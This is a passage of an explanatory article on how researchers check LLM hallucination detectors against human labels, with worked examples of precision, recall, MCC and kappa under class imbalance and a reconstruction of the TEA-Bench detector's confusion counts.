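# Human Checks of Automatic Hallucination Detection in Dialogue: Precision, MCC and Cohen's Kappa under Class Imbalance

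## How people check a hallucination detector, and the four counts behind every score

In research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, a hallucination is a factual claim for which the model had no source. Suppose a chatbot recommends a café two streets from the user's home, but the user never gave an address and the chatbot never consulted a map. The claim is ungrounded, meaning nobody can trace it to the sources the chatbot was allowed to use, such as the user's messages or the output of a tool. It is ungrounded even if the café exists. Some researchers use "hallucination" more narrowly, for false claims only.

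Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, report how often each model hallucinates. In dialogue benchmarks, another language model often judges each response, following a fixed prompt. That model and its prompt together are the detector, and a flag is its verdict that a response or claim contains a hallucination. To check how reliable the flags are, researchers have people label a sample of the same material and compare their labels with the detector's verdicts. Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with 150 responses in *TEA-Bench*, a benchmark of emotional support dialogue.

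### Why a model does the counting and people check it

Checking claims by hand is slow. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked two postgraduate students to pick out and verify the factual claims in ten answers to research questions. The answers contained more than 120 claims, and the job took around ten hours because the students had to understand the cited papers before judging whether the papers supported the claims. The benchmark has 950 multi-turn conversations, so at an hour per answer, checking one answer from each would take 950 hours for a single model. The detector's web searches for the same ten answers cost about 11 cents, not including the cost of running the model.

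Automatic detectors can miss hallucinations or raise false alarms. In *DiaHalu*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 as a detector on 1,103 dialogues that people had labelled, using a broad definition of hallucination that included irrelevance and faulty reasoning. Three quarters of GPT-4's flags were right, but it flagged only 38% of the hallucinated dialogues. *HalluDetect* (2025), a study of legal chatbots, tested two off-the-shelf detectors that caught 97% and 98% of the hallucinations, but about seven in ten of their flags were false alarms. Their developers had designed them for single questions and answers, and in conversation they flagged suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks.

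Newer systems still need checking. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared labels from seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, with human labels on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. The models agreed with a human annotator substantially less than two human annotators agreed with each other. The annotators had looked for factual errors, and for most pairings of detector and answering model, the detector's verdicts were closer to theirs when the prompt asked whether the answer was factually correct than when it asked whether a short reference answer supported it. Error rates therefore depend on the model, the prompt and the material, so benchmark developers cannot simply reuse a rate from another study.

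### The steps of a check

Researchers first choose the unit to label. Fan and colleagues label single claims, Sui and colleagues label whole responses, and Chen and colleagues label whole dialogues. A larger unit is more likely to contain an error, so the choice changes the prevalence, the share of items that annotators label as hallucinated. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, labelled 400 real chatbot conversations of two exchanges each. They found hallucinations in 31.4% of the 800 responses and in 40.8% of the conversations.

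The gap between the rate per claim and the rate per response can be far wider. If a response makes 20 claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being a hallucination, 18% of such responses will contain at least one. Anyone who calls hallucinations rare therefore has to say whether they mean per claim or per response. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents by NashNova Research, reports both the share of claims that are hallucinated and the share of responses that contain at least one such claim. It counts a claim as hallucinated only if the claim is ungrounded and outside evidence refutes it.

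The next step is to choose a sample. A random sample is the simplest, and its proportions match those of the full set, within sampling error. But it wastes effort when hallucinations are rare. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, two experts read 1,161 real reviews and found 20 hallucinations, or 1.7%. A random sample of 150 would have contained two or three.

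Researchers therefore often sample some kinds of answers more heavily than others. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) favoured answers that shared the fewest words with a human-written answer, which raised the hallucinated share to about 35%. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) sampled claims that one detector had accepted and an equal number it had rejected. Either method is fine as long as nobody treats the sample's raw shares as those of the full set. The usual correction is to weight each group in the sample by its size in the whole population, as *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) does for detectors of agent behaviour.

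The annotators also need written instructions, because much depends on how they label borderline cases. For example, "many people sleep better after a walk" could be read as a factual claim or as encouragement. Chen and colleagues had their annotators label a trial batch and debate it with outside experts until the scope of each label was clear, then label the full set. Sui and colleagues gave their annotators the detector's own prompt so that people and model applied the same rule. Several people often label at least some of the same items. Ren and colleagues had three annotators independently label 200 conversations, with a lead annotator settling disagreements, before one of them labelled another 200 alone.

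Annotators should not see the detector's verdicts while they label. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), a dialogue study about social bias rather than hallucination, shows how much this can matter. Three annotators labelled 125 responses blind, and their majority label matched the language model's in 79% of cases. They then reviewed the cases where they had differed from the model, this time seeing its label and reasoning, and judged whether its label was acceptable. Agreement rose to 97%. Part of that rise may come from annotators correcting their own slips, and finding a label acceptable is a softer test than choosing it oneself. Hida and colleagues therefore treat only the blind figure as a measure of agreement.

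*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of code hallucination, has a milder version of the same problem. The researchers labelled 138 responses blind, re-examined and resolved every disagreement with the detector, and then reported 94% agreement between the detector and the resulting labels. Because they reviewed only the disagreements, the review could raise agreement but not lower it. Agreement with the original blind labels would have been more informative.

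The researchers then compare the detector's labels with the annotators' labels. If the two match well enough, they run the detector on everything the annotators did not read. *DialFork* (2026), which tests conversational agents, takes this approach. It uses human judgments on a sample to calibrate a language model, which then judges the full set of dialogues. The paper describes the model as "not a second ground truth".

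### The two-by-two table

When the detector and the annotators each label responses as hallucinated or not, every response falls into one of four cells. Here is an invented example with 100 responses.

| | Annotators: hallucination | Annotators: no hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector flags** | 15 true positives (TP) | 10 false positives (FP) | 25 |
| **Detector does not flag** | 5 false negatives (FN) | 70 true negatives (TN) | 75 |
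| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

"Positive" means the detector reported a hallucination, and "true" means the annotators agree with the verdict. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinated code, uses the same convention. It helps to check which convention a study uses, because treating clean responses as the positive class gives different precision and recall from the same table.

Every score in such a check comes from these four counts. Accuracy is the share of all items on which detector and annotators agree. Precision is the share of flags that the annotators confirm. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of non-hallucinated items that it does not flag. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is closer to the lower of the two.

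| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all items | 20/100 = 20% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 85/100 = 85% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 15/25 = 60% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 15/20 = 75% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 70/80 = 87.5% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 30/45 = 0.67 |

So a detector with 85% accuracy can still be wrong in four out of ten flags. This happens because the 70 true negatives, which are easy agreements, raise accuracy but are not used to calculate precision.

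Recall and F1 do not count true negatives either. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) studied hallucinations in industrial workflows run by several AI agents. Its detector missed 12 hallucinations that people caught and flagged 36 runs that people considered correct, for a recall of 92.2% and a precision of 79.7%. Those figures fit 141 true positives, which gives an F1 of 0.85. These scores would be the same whether the detector had correctly passed over ten clean runs or ten thousand. Researchers disagree about whether that is a defect, and the answer depends on what a reader wants to know.

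### What a review of the flags alone leaves out

If annotators check only the items that the detector flagged, they can fill in only the top row of the table. This focuses their time on the items most likely to contain hallucinations and is enough to calculate precision. But recall also requires the number of false negatives, which are among the items nobody read. In the invented example, a review of the 25 flagged items would give a precision of 60% whether the detector had missed 5 hallucinations or 50, although recall would be 75% in the first case and 23% in the second. Specificity, accuracy and prevalence also depend on the unflagged items, so they can't be calculated from this review either.

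In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) used a detector to compare claims in a model's answers with European heart guidelines, then reviewed all 606 of its flags by hand. Only 284 (47%) were genuine, meaning that the claim contradicted the guideline. Another 235 were detector errors, and the remaining 87 involved a different source or a different edition of the guideline. Counting every flag as a hallucination would have given about twice as many hallucinations as the detector actually found.

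To check for errors the detector had missed, an experienced internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. The sample included 11 claims that a second language model had disputed, many more than a random sample would contain, and three of the five errors were among them. Weighting for this lowered the estimated error rate among accepted claims from 5% to 3.2%, or about 452 errors in 14,274 accepted claims, with a 95% interval from 95 to 963.

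With 284 genuine flags and an estimated 452 missed errors, recall is about 39%. Using the ends of the interval instead of 452, it could be anywhere from 23% to 75%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five errors, and because the internist judged clinical correctness while the review of the flags asked about contradiction with the guideline. Even a wide range for recall is more than a review of the flags alone could have provided, and it required only a hundred extra labels from one expert.

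### The detector that never flags

Now suppose hallucinations are rare, and the annotators find them in only 5 of 100 responses. A broken detector that never flags anything would have no true positives, no false positives, 5 false negatives and 95 true negatives, so its accuracy would be 95%.

A working detector can have the same score. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares GPT-5 mini's judgments of which answers were incorrect with human labels on 1,853 answers. The model caught 869 of the 873 incorrect answers and wrongly flagged 83 of the 980 correct ones, for an accuracy of 95.3%. Nearly half the answers were incorrect, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored only 53%. On the peer reviews in *HalluPeer*, that detector would have scored 98.3%.

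Researchers call a prevalence far from one half class imbalance, and hallucinations can also be the larger class. On one of the three question sets that Valjakka and colleagues used, people labelled 72.3% of the answers as hallucinated, so a detector that flagged everything would be 72.3% accurate there. Recall is zero for a detector that never flags an answer, and specificity is zero for one that always does, but accuracy doesn't reveal either failure. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a paper on language models that interpret satellite and aerial images, gives the usual warning that accuracy can look too good when the classes are unequal.

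Researchers agree on this but not on what to report in place of accuracy, and both sides of the dispute cite class imbalance as their reason. Much of the dispute concerns Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two labellers agree beyond what their own label frequencies would produce by chance. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), a study of chatbots and users with psychosis, uses kappa in preference to F1 because the researchers expected unequal classes. Sui and colleagues cite imbalance as their reason for adding kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the two sets of yes/no labels. *SPASM* (2026), a study of simulated dialogue, keeps kappa but also reports the raw agreement between annotators because of imbalance.

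*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) drops kappa because its labels are skewed, and instead reports AC1 and PABAK, which estimate chance agreement differently. Hida and colleagues also report AC1 first and move kappa to an appendix. On their blind labels, agreement between people and model is 0.70 by AC1 and 0.31 by kappa.

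## The TEA-Bench check of 150 dialogue responses

Sui and colleagues published precision, recall, F1, MCC and kappa for the same 150 responses, so readers can compare the measures on one set of labels. They did not publish the four confusion-matrix counts, but the scores have enough decimal places for readers to calculate them.

### What TEA-Bench measures

TEA-Bench tests how well a language model supports someone in distress through sympathy and practical advice. Sui and colleagues presented it at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Each of its 81 scenarios describes a person's trouble and specifies a local time, a city and a type of place, such as a café or an office. The model starts without the time or place but can look them up with tools. Other tools let it search maps, weather records, news, Wikipedia, music listings and Reddit.

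A second language model simulates the user, and a conversation lasts at most 15 turns. Sui and colleagues ran nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without the 31 tools. A model without tools has only the information the user has given it, so any nearby park it names is a guess unless the user mentioned that park first.

The detector labels whether each response contains factual content and whether any of that content is hallucinated. Sui and colleagues use these labels to calculate three figures for each dialogue. Suppose a dialogue has eight responses, of which five contain factual content and two contain a hallucination. The share of responses with factual content is 5/8, or 63%, and the share with a hallucination is 2/8, or 25%. The hallucination rate is 2/5, or 40%, because it counts only responses with factual content. They then average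 each figure across dialogues, so long and short dialogues count equally.

The detector also affects the conversation. When it flags a response, it writes a short description of the invented detail, and the simulated user's next prompt includes that description with instructions to react with doubt. A false alarm may lead the user to question a park that the model found on a map, and a miss may lead the user to agree to visit one that the model made up. An error in one turn can therefore change the later responses that the detector judges.

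### How the detector decides

The detector is a language model with a long prompt. It receives the whole dialogue, including tool results, but judges only the last response. The prompt sets out five steps:

1. Decide whether the response contains facts or advice that depend on the user's actual surroundings, such as a place, an event, the time or the weather. Sympathy does not count, and neither does generic coping advice, such as keeping a journal or listening to music.
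2. Break that content into the smallest separate pieces of information. If there are none, record that the response has no factual content.
3. Trace each piece to something the user said earlier or to the result of an earlier tool call.
4. Allow reasonable abstractions from grounded information. Once a tool has returned a park, for example, the response may describe it as quiet or mention its trees.
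5. Flag the response if at least one piece has no source and is not a reasonable abstraction.

In an invented example of how the steps apply, a user who has just lost a job is sitting in a café, and the model suggests ways to get through the afternoon.

| Last response | Earlier map search | Factual content? | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Try writing down how today felt." | None | No | No |
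| "Elm Park is close to you." | None | Yes | Yes |
| "Elm Park is close to you." | Found Elm Park 400 metres away | Yes | No |
| "Elm Park is close to you, and it has lots of trees." | Found Elm Park 400 metres away | Yes | No |
| "There's a free concert in Elm Park at six." | Found Elm Park 400 metres away | Yes | Yes |

The sentence about Elm Park is a hallucination unless the map search supports it. The concert is a hallucination even though the park is grounded, because it is a new event with no source. One invented detail is enough for a flag, so a response with one invented fact and four grounded ones gets the same label as one that is entirely invented. Suggesting a walk unprompted is not flagged, because the prompt does not treat initiative as hallucination.

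A harder case is a response that suggests "a walk in a nearby park" when the model has made no map search. The prompt permits vague references "that abstract over grounded tool results", which implies that a search has to come first. But it requires strict grounding only for entities that the response names or makes uniquely identifiable, and by that rule the phrase is fine without a search. Two careful readers, or a reader and a language model, could therefore label this response differently.

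An invented detail can also come to count as grounded if the simulated user repeats it. Suppose the model makes up Elm Park, the detector misses it, and the user replies "okay, I'll try Elm Park". A later response that names the park can be traced to the user and would pass step 3, so one miss can lead the detector to miss several repetitions of the same invention.

Sui and colleagues do not name the language model that runs this prompt, so anyone who reuses the prompt would have to check it again.

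### The labels and the published scores

Sui and colleagues drew the 150 responses by picking a random dialogue and then a random reply within it. This method favors replies in shorter dialogues, so a reply in a dialogue with five replies is three times as likely to be picked as one in a dialogue with fifteen. That suits TEA-Bench because its published figures also give each dialogue equal weight.

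Three annotators from a commercial crowdsourcing platform labelled 50 responses each. They followed the detector's prompt, recording whether each response contained factual content and whether that content was hallucinated. Before starting, they had two hours of training and practised on 20 other dialogues, with feedback from the lead researcher. Each annotator also scored 50 whole dialogues for the quality of the support. The two tasks took each person about ten hours at $25 an hour, or about $750 for all three. Only one person labelled each response, so the check can't measure how often annotators agree. Sui and colleagues write that the annotators worked independently, but don't say whether they could see the detector's verdicts.

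The table gives the scores for both labels. The recall and MCC for factual content are calculated from the counts worked out in the next part; the other eight scores are published.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.8947 | 0.7612 | 0.8226 | 0.7056 | 0.6990 |
| Factual content | 0.9238 | 0.866 (from counts) | 0.894 | 0.622 (from counts) | 0.6179 |

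Sui and colleagues added MCC and kappa "[d]ue to the imbalance between grounded and hallucinated factual claims". They conclude from the precision, MCC and kappa in the hallucination row that most flags correspond to ungrounded content. Their discussion does not mention the recall of 0.76, which means the detector missed about a quarter of the hallucinated responses.

### Recovering the counts

*The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) used this kind of arithmetic to look for mistakes in published results. It tried to rebuild the two-by-two tables behind 2,456 results and searched them for contradictions. About a third of the results came with too few scores to rebuild a table.

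Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, developed tests of whether any table of whole numbers could have produced a given set of scores. They note that researchers rarely publish the table. To allow for rounding, they treat each score as a range, so 0.8947 stands for any value from 0.89465 to 0.89475. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, describe the simplest form of this search, which lists every possible table and keeps those that reproduce every score within its range.

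Both papers assume that the reader knows how many items are truly positive. Here the reader knows only the total, 150, so the search must also cover every possible number of hallucinated responses. There are 585,276 ways to divide 150 responses among the four cells, and only one of them, which can also be found by hand, gives all five scores in the hallucination row.

Precision, TP/(TP + FP), is 0.8947 after rounding. With at most 150 flags, only 17/19 and equal fractions such as 34/38 or 51/57 round to this value, so the number of true positives must be a multiple of 17.

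Recall, TP/(TP + FN), must round to 0.7612. With 34 true positives, this would require about 44.7 hallucinated responses, which is impossible. Among the multiples of 17, only 51 and 102 work, since 51/67 and 102/134 both round to 0.7612. Filling in the remaining cells so that the total is 150 leaves two possible tables.

| TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
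| 51 | 6 | 16 | 77 | 0.8947 | 0.7612 | 0.8226 | 0.7056 | 0.6990 |
| 102 | 12 | 32 | 4 | 0.8947 | 0.7612 | 0.8226 | 0.0081 | 0.0072 |

F1 cannot decide between them, since it depends only on precision and recall. MCC can, because it also uses the true negatives:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

With 51 true positives, the MCC is (51 × 77 − 6 × 16) / √(57 × 67 × 83 × 93) = 3,831 / 5,429.4 = 0.7056, which is the published value. With 102 true positives, it is 24 / 2,966.3, or about 0.01.

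Kappa is consistent with the same table. The detector and the annotators agree on 51 + 77 = 128 of the 150 responses, or 85.3%. The annotators label 67 responses as hallucinated and the detector flags 57. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, they would still agree on (67 × 57 + 83 × 93) / 150² = 51.3% of responses on average. Kappa is the agreement above this chance level, divided by the maximum possible agreement above it: (0.8533 − 0.5128) / (1 − 0.5128) = 0.699.

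The detector in the rejected table would have been useless, because it would have flagged hallucinated responses and other responses at almost the same rate (76% and 75%). Its precision would still have been 89%, because 89% of the responses were hallucinated. Readers could not have ruled this table out from the published precision, recall and F1 alone. In this check, MCC and kappa therefore add information about the true negatives, but reporting the number of hallucinated responses in the sample would have given readers the same information.

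The counts for the factual content row are easier to recover. A positive here is a response that contains factual content. The precision is 0.9238, and the only fraction with a denominator of 150 or less that rounds to it is 97/105, which gives 97 true positives and 8 false positives. F1 is then 194/(202 + FN), which equals 0.894 only if there are 15 false negatives. That leaves 30 true negatives. These counts give a kappa of 0.6179, the same as the published value. Kappa was not used to find the counts, so the match is a useful check on them.

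| Label | TP | FP | FN | TN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 51 | 6 | 16 | 77 | 150 |
| Factual content | 97 | 8 | 15 | 30 | 150 |

These counts were reconstructed from rounded scores, and Sui and colleagues have not confirmed them. They are reliable only if the scores contain no typing errors and both rows cover the full sample. There is good evidence that the full sample was used. With the other three hallucination counts fixed, only 77 true negatives give an MCC of 0.7056, and 77 also brings the total to 150. The MCC would be 0.7042 with 76 true negatives and 0.7069 with 78.

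### How unbalanced the sample was

The annotators found hallucinations in 67 of the 150 responses (45%), which is close to an even split. A detector that never flagged anything would have been correct on only 55% of the responses, compared with 85% for the real detector, so accuracy alone would have been enough to tell them apart.

Sui and colleagues refer to an imbalance among factual claims, though, and only 112 of the 150 responses had factual content. If the annotators labelled a response as hallucinated only when they also labelled it as factual, as the prompt requires, then 67 of those 112 responses (60%) were hallucinated. That is still a mild imbalance, with hallucinations as the larger class. The split between individual claims could be different, since a response with one invented fact may also contain several grounded ones. Sui and colleagues may therefore be right about claims,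 but their scores are for responses, where the imbalance is small.

The factual content label is less balanced than the hallucination label. The annotators found factual content in 112 of the 150 responses, so a detector that gave every response this label would have been 75% accurate. The actual detector labeled 127 correctly, or 85%. Imbalance is therefore a stronger reason for caution about this row than about the hallucination row.

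The sample also seems to contain more hallucinations than the average for TEA-Bench dialogues. The detector flagged 57 of the 150 responses (38%), while the main results show an average of 27% across the nine models, with and without tools. A sample drawn evenly from those dialogues would have about 40 flags, and chance alone would rarely raise that to 57. The average without tools is 34%, or about 52 flags in 150, so many of the sampled dialogues may have come from models without tools. Sui and colleagues do not say how many responses they took from each model or setting.

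The detector is mainly used to compare models, and the share of responses it flags ranges from 5% to 61% depending on the model and whether it has tools. A nearly balanced sample is useful for studying the detector because it contains plenty of both kinds of response, but it is a poor guide to how often a flag is correct when only 5% of responses are flagged.

### Where the errors are

The detector made 22 errors about hallucination, and 16 of them were misses. The annotators agreed with 51 of its 57 flags, though with so few flags the true precision could be several points higher or lower. They found hallucinations in 16 of the 93 responses it did not flag, or 17%.

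The detector's misses outnumber its false alarms by ten, so it undercounts hallucinated responses despite its high precision. It flags 38% of responses as hallucinated, compared with the annotators' 45%.

Misses also matter when people use the detector as a filter. Sui and colleagues built TEA-Dialog, a training set of 365 dialogues, by selecting dialogues with high quality scores and no flags. If 17% of unflagged responses contain a hallucination, many dialogues with no flags will contain at least one. The share in TEA-Dialog is probably lower, because more of its dialogues come from models with low hallucination rates and because Sui and colleagues added a round of human filtering, which seems necessary given these counts.

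The detector may have missed some hallucinations because it found no factual content in step 2, which left it nothing to trace. It found none in 15 responses where the annotators did, so this could explain up to 15 of the 16 missed hallucinations. At least one must have another cause, such as the detector accepting a source that the annotators did not. The published scores cannot narrow this down, because they are calculated separately for each label. A table showing both labels for each response would, and the developers would then know which part of the prompt to fix. They should change the definition of factual content if most misses come from overlooked facts, or look at the rules for sources and abstractions if most come from bad tracing.

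### Responses with nothing to check

The annotators found no factual content in 38 of the 150 responses. Under the prompt, these responses cannot contain hallucinations, and most should be easy for the detector to classify correctly. For example, a response that only validates the user's feelings contains no place or event to trace. Each one the detector leaves unflagged still counts as a true negative and raises accuracy, specificity, MCC and kappa.

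If all six false alarms fell on responses with factual content, the detector would have 51 true positives, 6 false positives, 16 false negatives and 39 true negatives among those 112 responses. Precision and recall would not change, but specificity would fall from 93% to 87%, kappa from 0.70 to 0.61 and MCC from 0.71 to 0.62.

All six false alarms could instead be among the eight responses in which the detector found factual content but the annotators did not. The detector would then have no false alarms among the 112 responses with factual content, and its MCC there would be 0.75. So the responses without factual content may have raised or lowered the published MCC. If two of the six false alarms fell on responses with factual content, the MCC would be about the same whether or not the responses without factual content were included.

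Which responses the check should use depends on the figure it is meant to support. The share of all responses that contain a hallucination includes responses without facts, so a check of that figure should include them too, as the published scores do. The hallucination rate covers only responses with factual content, so the 112 responses are the more relevant test of the hallucination label. The detector's errors about factual content also affect this rate, because they change its denominator. In this sample, the rate is 60% (67/112) by the annotators' labels and 54% (57/105) by the detector's.

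## The case for precision and recall

Some people act on a hallucination detector's flags, for instance by deleting a sentence or warning a user, and want to know how often the flags are right. Others rely on the responses it did not flag and want to know how many hallucinations it missed. Precision directly addresses the first concern, and recall the second.

### The argument from use

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued for using precision and recall in biology, where the things researchers search for are often rare. In their simplest example, a classifier correctly classifies 60% of the positives and 60% of the negatives among 20 items. With ten positives, it makes six correct flags and four false ones; with five, it makes three correct flags and six false ones. Accuracy is 60% both times, but precision falls from 60%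 to 33%. MCC also falls, from 0.20 to 0.17, but few readers could tell from those numbers that two flags in three are now wrong. Saito and Rehmsmeier call precision "a direct and intuitive measure" of how many flags are correct.

They also tested programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that help regulate other genes. In one test, only 111 of 13,555 candidates from a worm genome were known microRNA genes. A program called RNAmicro ranked a known gene above another candidate 89% of the time, but its precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was about 5%. A biologist testing its candidates in the laboratory would have spent nearly all the time on false positives.

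In hallucination detection, false flags can also create new errors. Masimov and colleagues had a language model rewrite every medical claim that their detector flagged as contradicting the guidelines. The detector flagged 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guidelines, and rewriting turned 15 of them into errors. Of the 49 genuine errors in the final answers, 17 came from the corrections. The researchers conclude that a detector's precision "must be measured, not assumed".

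Ren and colleagues put more weight on missed hallucinations. They tested six open-weight models as detectors on real chatbot conversations, and the model with the highest recall caught 72% of the hallucinations. They concluded that these models were not ready for medicine or law, because even that model missed more than a quarter of them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the finding may not apply to newer ones. The reasoning still does, because high precision does not help a patient who relies on a hallucination the detector missed.

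### Choosing between false flags and misses

A stricter detector usually makes fewer false flags but misses more hallucinations. Masimov and colleagues ran their detector with four methods of retrieving guideline passages and counted how many led to a flag on each claim. The table shows the results when a claim counts as flagged only if enough methods led to a flag.

| Retrieval methods that must agree | Claims flagged | Genuine hallucinations among them | Precision | Recall |
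|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 160 | 59 | 37% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 110 | 46 | 42% | 78% |
| At least 3 | 75 | 38 | 51% | 64% |
| All 4 | 55 | 31 | 56% | 53% |

Recall here counts only the 59 hallucinations that at least one method caught, so the first row is 100% by definition and the true values are all lower.

Some detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so researchers can choose the cut-off. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical language models, sets the cut-off to catch a fixed share of hallucinations and reports the precision at that point. Precision fell as the share rose from 50% to 90%, but for two of the four models it was still about 74% at the 90% level. The TEA-Bench detector gives only a yes or no, so its check produces a single pair of values.

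The right balance between precision and recall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *HalluPeer* treats recall as the main measure for screening peer reviews, because hallucinations are rare and a person can reread whatever the detector flags. Its fine-tuned Qwen3-32B flagged 272 of 1,161 reviews, including all 20 that contained a hallucination. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 17 of the 20 and made about three false flags, judging by its false positive rate of 0.3%. Precision was therefore 7% for the fine-tuned model and about 85% for Claude. Using the fine-tuned model would mean rereading about 250 more reviews to find three more hallucinations, or about 84 reviews for each. A journal might accept the extra work if a false criticism could get a good paper rejected, but a busy editor might not.

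*Delulu* has the opposite priority. It describes flags that are rarely wrong as "the operationally important property" for a detector that warns programmers about invented code. The benchmark has 1,951 hallucinated completions and 1,951 correct ones. The published rates imply that Claude 4.6 Sonnet wrongly flagged about 24 correct completions and missed about 254 hallucinated ones, while GPT-5.2-Codex wrongly flagged about 61 and missed about 172. GPT-5.2-Codex has the higher F1 (0.94 against 0.93) and the higher MCC (0.88 against 0.86), but Claude might still be better for programmers who would start ignoring warnings after a few false alarms. Neither score helps with that choice, because it depends on how the programmers would react.

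A system can also use two detectors in sequence. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, started with a detector that caught almost every hallucination but had a precision of only 36% to 57%. It often flagged incomplete answers and refusals. GPT-5 then reread every flagged answer and kept the flag only if the answer contained a contradiction or an unsupported addition. This step could remove false flags, but it could not recover hallucinations that the first detector had missed, because GPT-5 reread only flagged answers. Recall therefore matters most for the detector that reads every answer, and precision for the model that makes the final decision.

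### How certain the TEA-Bench scores are

Sui and colleagues report precision and recall to four decimal places, which suggests far more certainty than 57 flags can support. Another random sample would have given different values.

A confidence interval shows how large that sampling error might be. If researchers repeated the check many times with new samples and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the detector's true precision, which is the precision they would find if people labelled every response the way they labelled the samples.

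The textbook 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share in a sample of n items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that this works badly in small samples, especially when the share is close to 0 or 1. If the annotators had confirmed all 57 flags, the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 57 correct flags do not prove that the detector never makes a false one.

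The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It includes every possible true share for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that possible share instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 57 correct flags out of 57, the Wilson interval runs from 94% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares methods in simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for yes/no data with 15 to 100 items. All three groups in the table are within that size range. The last column assumes a sample of 600 responses with the same proportions.

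| Measure | Observed | 95% interval | 95% interval with 600 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 51/57 = 89% | 79% to 95% | 85% to 93% |
| Recall | 51/67 = 76% | 65% to 85% | 71% to 81% |
| Hallucinated share of unflagged responses | 16/93 = 17% | 11% to 26% | 14% to 21% |

So between one in twenty and one in five of the detector's flags could be wrong, but most are right either way. Recall is less certain, and the detector could be missing 15% to 35% of hallucinated responses.

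Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many labels, because the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size. The TEA-Bench annotation cost about $750, including the scoring of 150 dialogues, so labeling 450 more responses would have cost less than $2,250. Halving the interval for precision alone would be cheaper, since annotators would need to read only about 170 more flagged responses. Narrowing the interval for recall requires annotators to check unflagged responses for missed hallucinations too. More labels would not correct mistakes that the annotators make consistently.

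The problem is worse for models that rarely hallucinate. The detector flagged only 5% of one model's responses in TEA-Bench, so a random sample of 150 of those responses would contain seven or eight flags. If seven of eight flags were correct, the interval for precision would run from 53% to 98%. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### What the errors do in TEA-Bench

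In TEA-Bench, a flag prompts doubt in the simulated user, which can change the conversation and lower the model's score for emotional support. A language model scores each finished dialogue, with instructions to treat the user's reactions as the main evidence and to give lower marks when the user resists or questions a suggestion. The scoring model receives the conversation but not the tool results. If a model correctly recommends a park it found on a map and the detector wrongly flags it, the scoring model cannot determine that the user's doubt was unjustified.

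A miss can have the opposite effect. If the simulated user agrees to attend an invented concert, the model may score higher on effectiveness, which depends on whether the user accepts its suggestions.

According to the annotators' labels, about one in nine of these expressions of doubt is undeserved. False flags make up 4% of all responses (6 of 150) and misses 11% (16 of 150). If errors were independent, 28% of dialogues with eight responses would contain at least one false flag and 59% at least one miss. The true figures are probably lower, because errors are likely to cluster in certain dialogues. Sui and colleagues do not estimate how much the errors change the scores, but they could do so by rerunning some dialogues with the false flags removed.

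For the TEA-Dialog training set, misses matter more than false flags. A false flag removes a good dialogue, which does little harm if there are plenty of others, while a miss puts an invented fact into the training data unless the additional human filtering catches it.

Sui and colleagues trained two models on part of this set. In scenarios outside the training data, the detector flagged 15.8% of the trained Qwen3-8B's responses, compared with 5.4% for the untrained model across all scenarios. Hallucinations left in the training data may have contributed to the higher rate. But the trained model also made factual claims more often and was trained on only 60 scenarios, so the cause cannot be determined from this comparison.

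### The objection about true negatives

Critics object that precision and recall both ignore true negatives, which throws away a quarter of the table.

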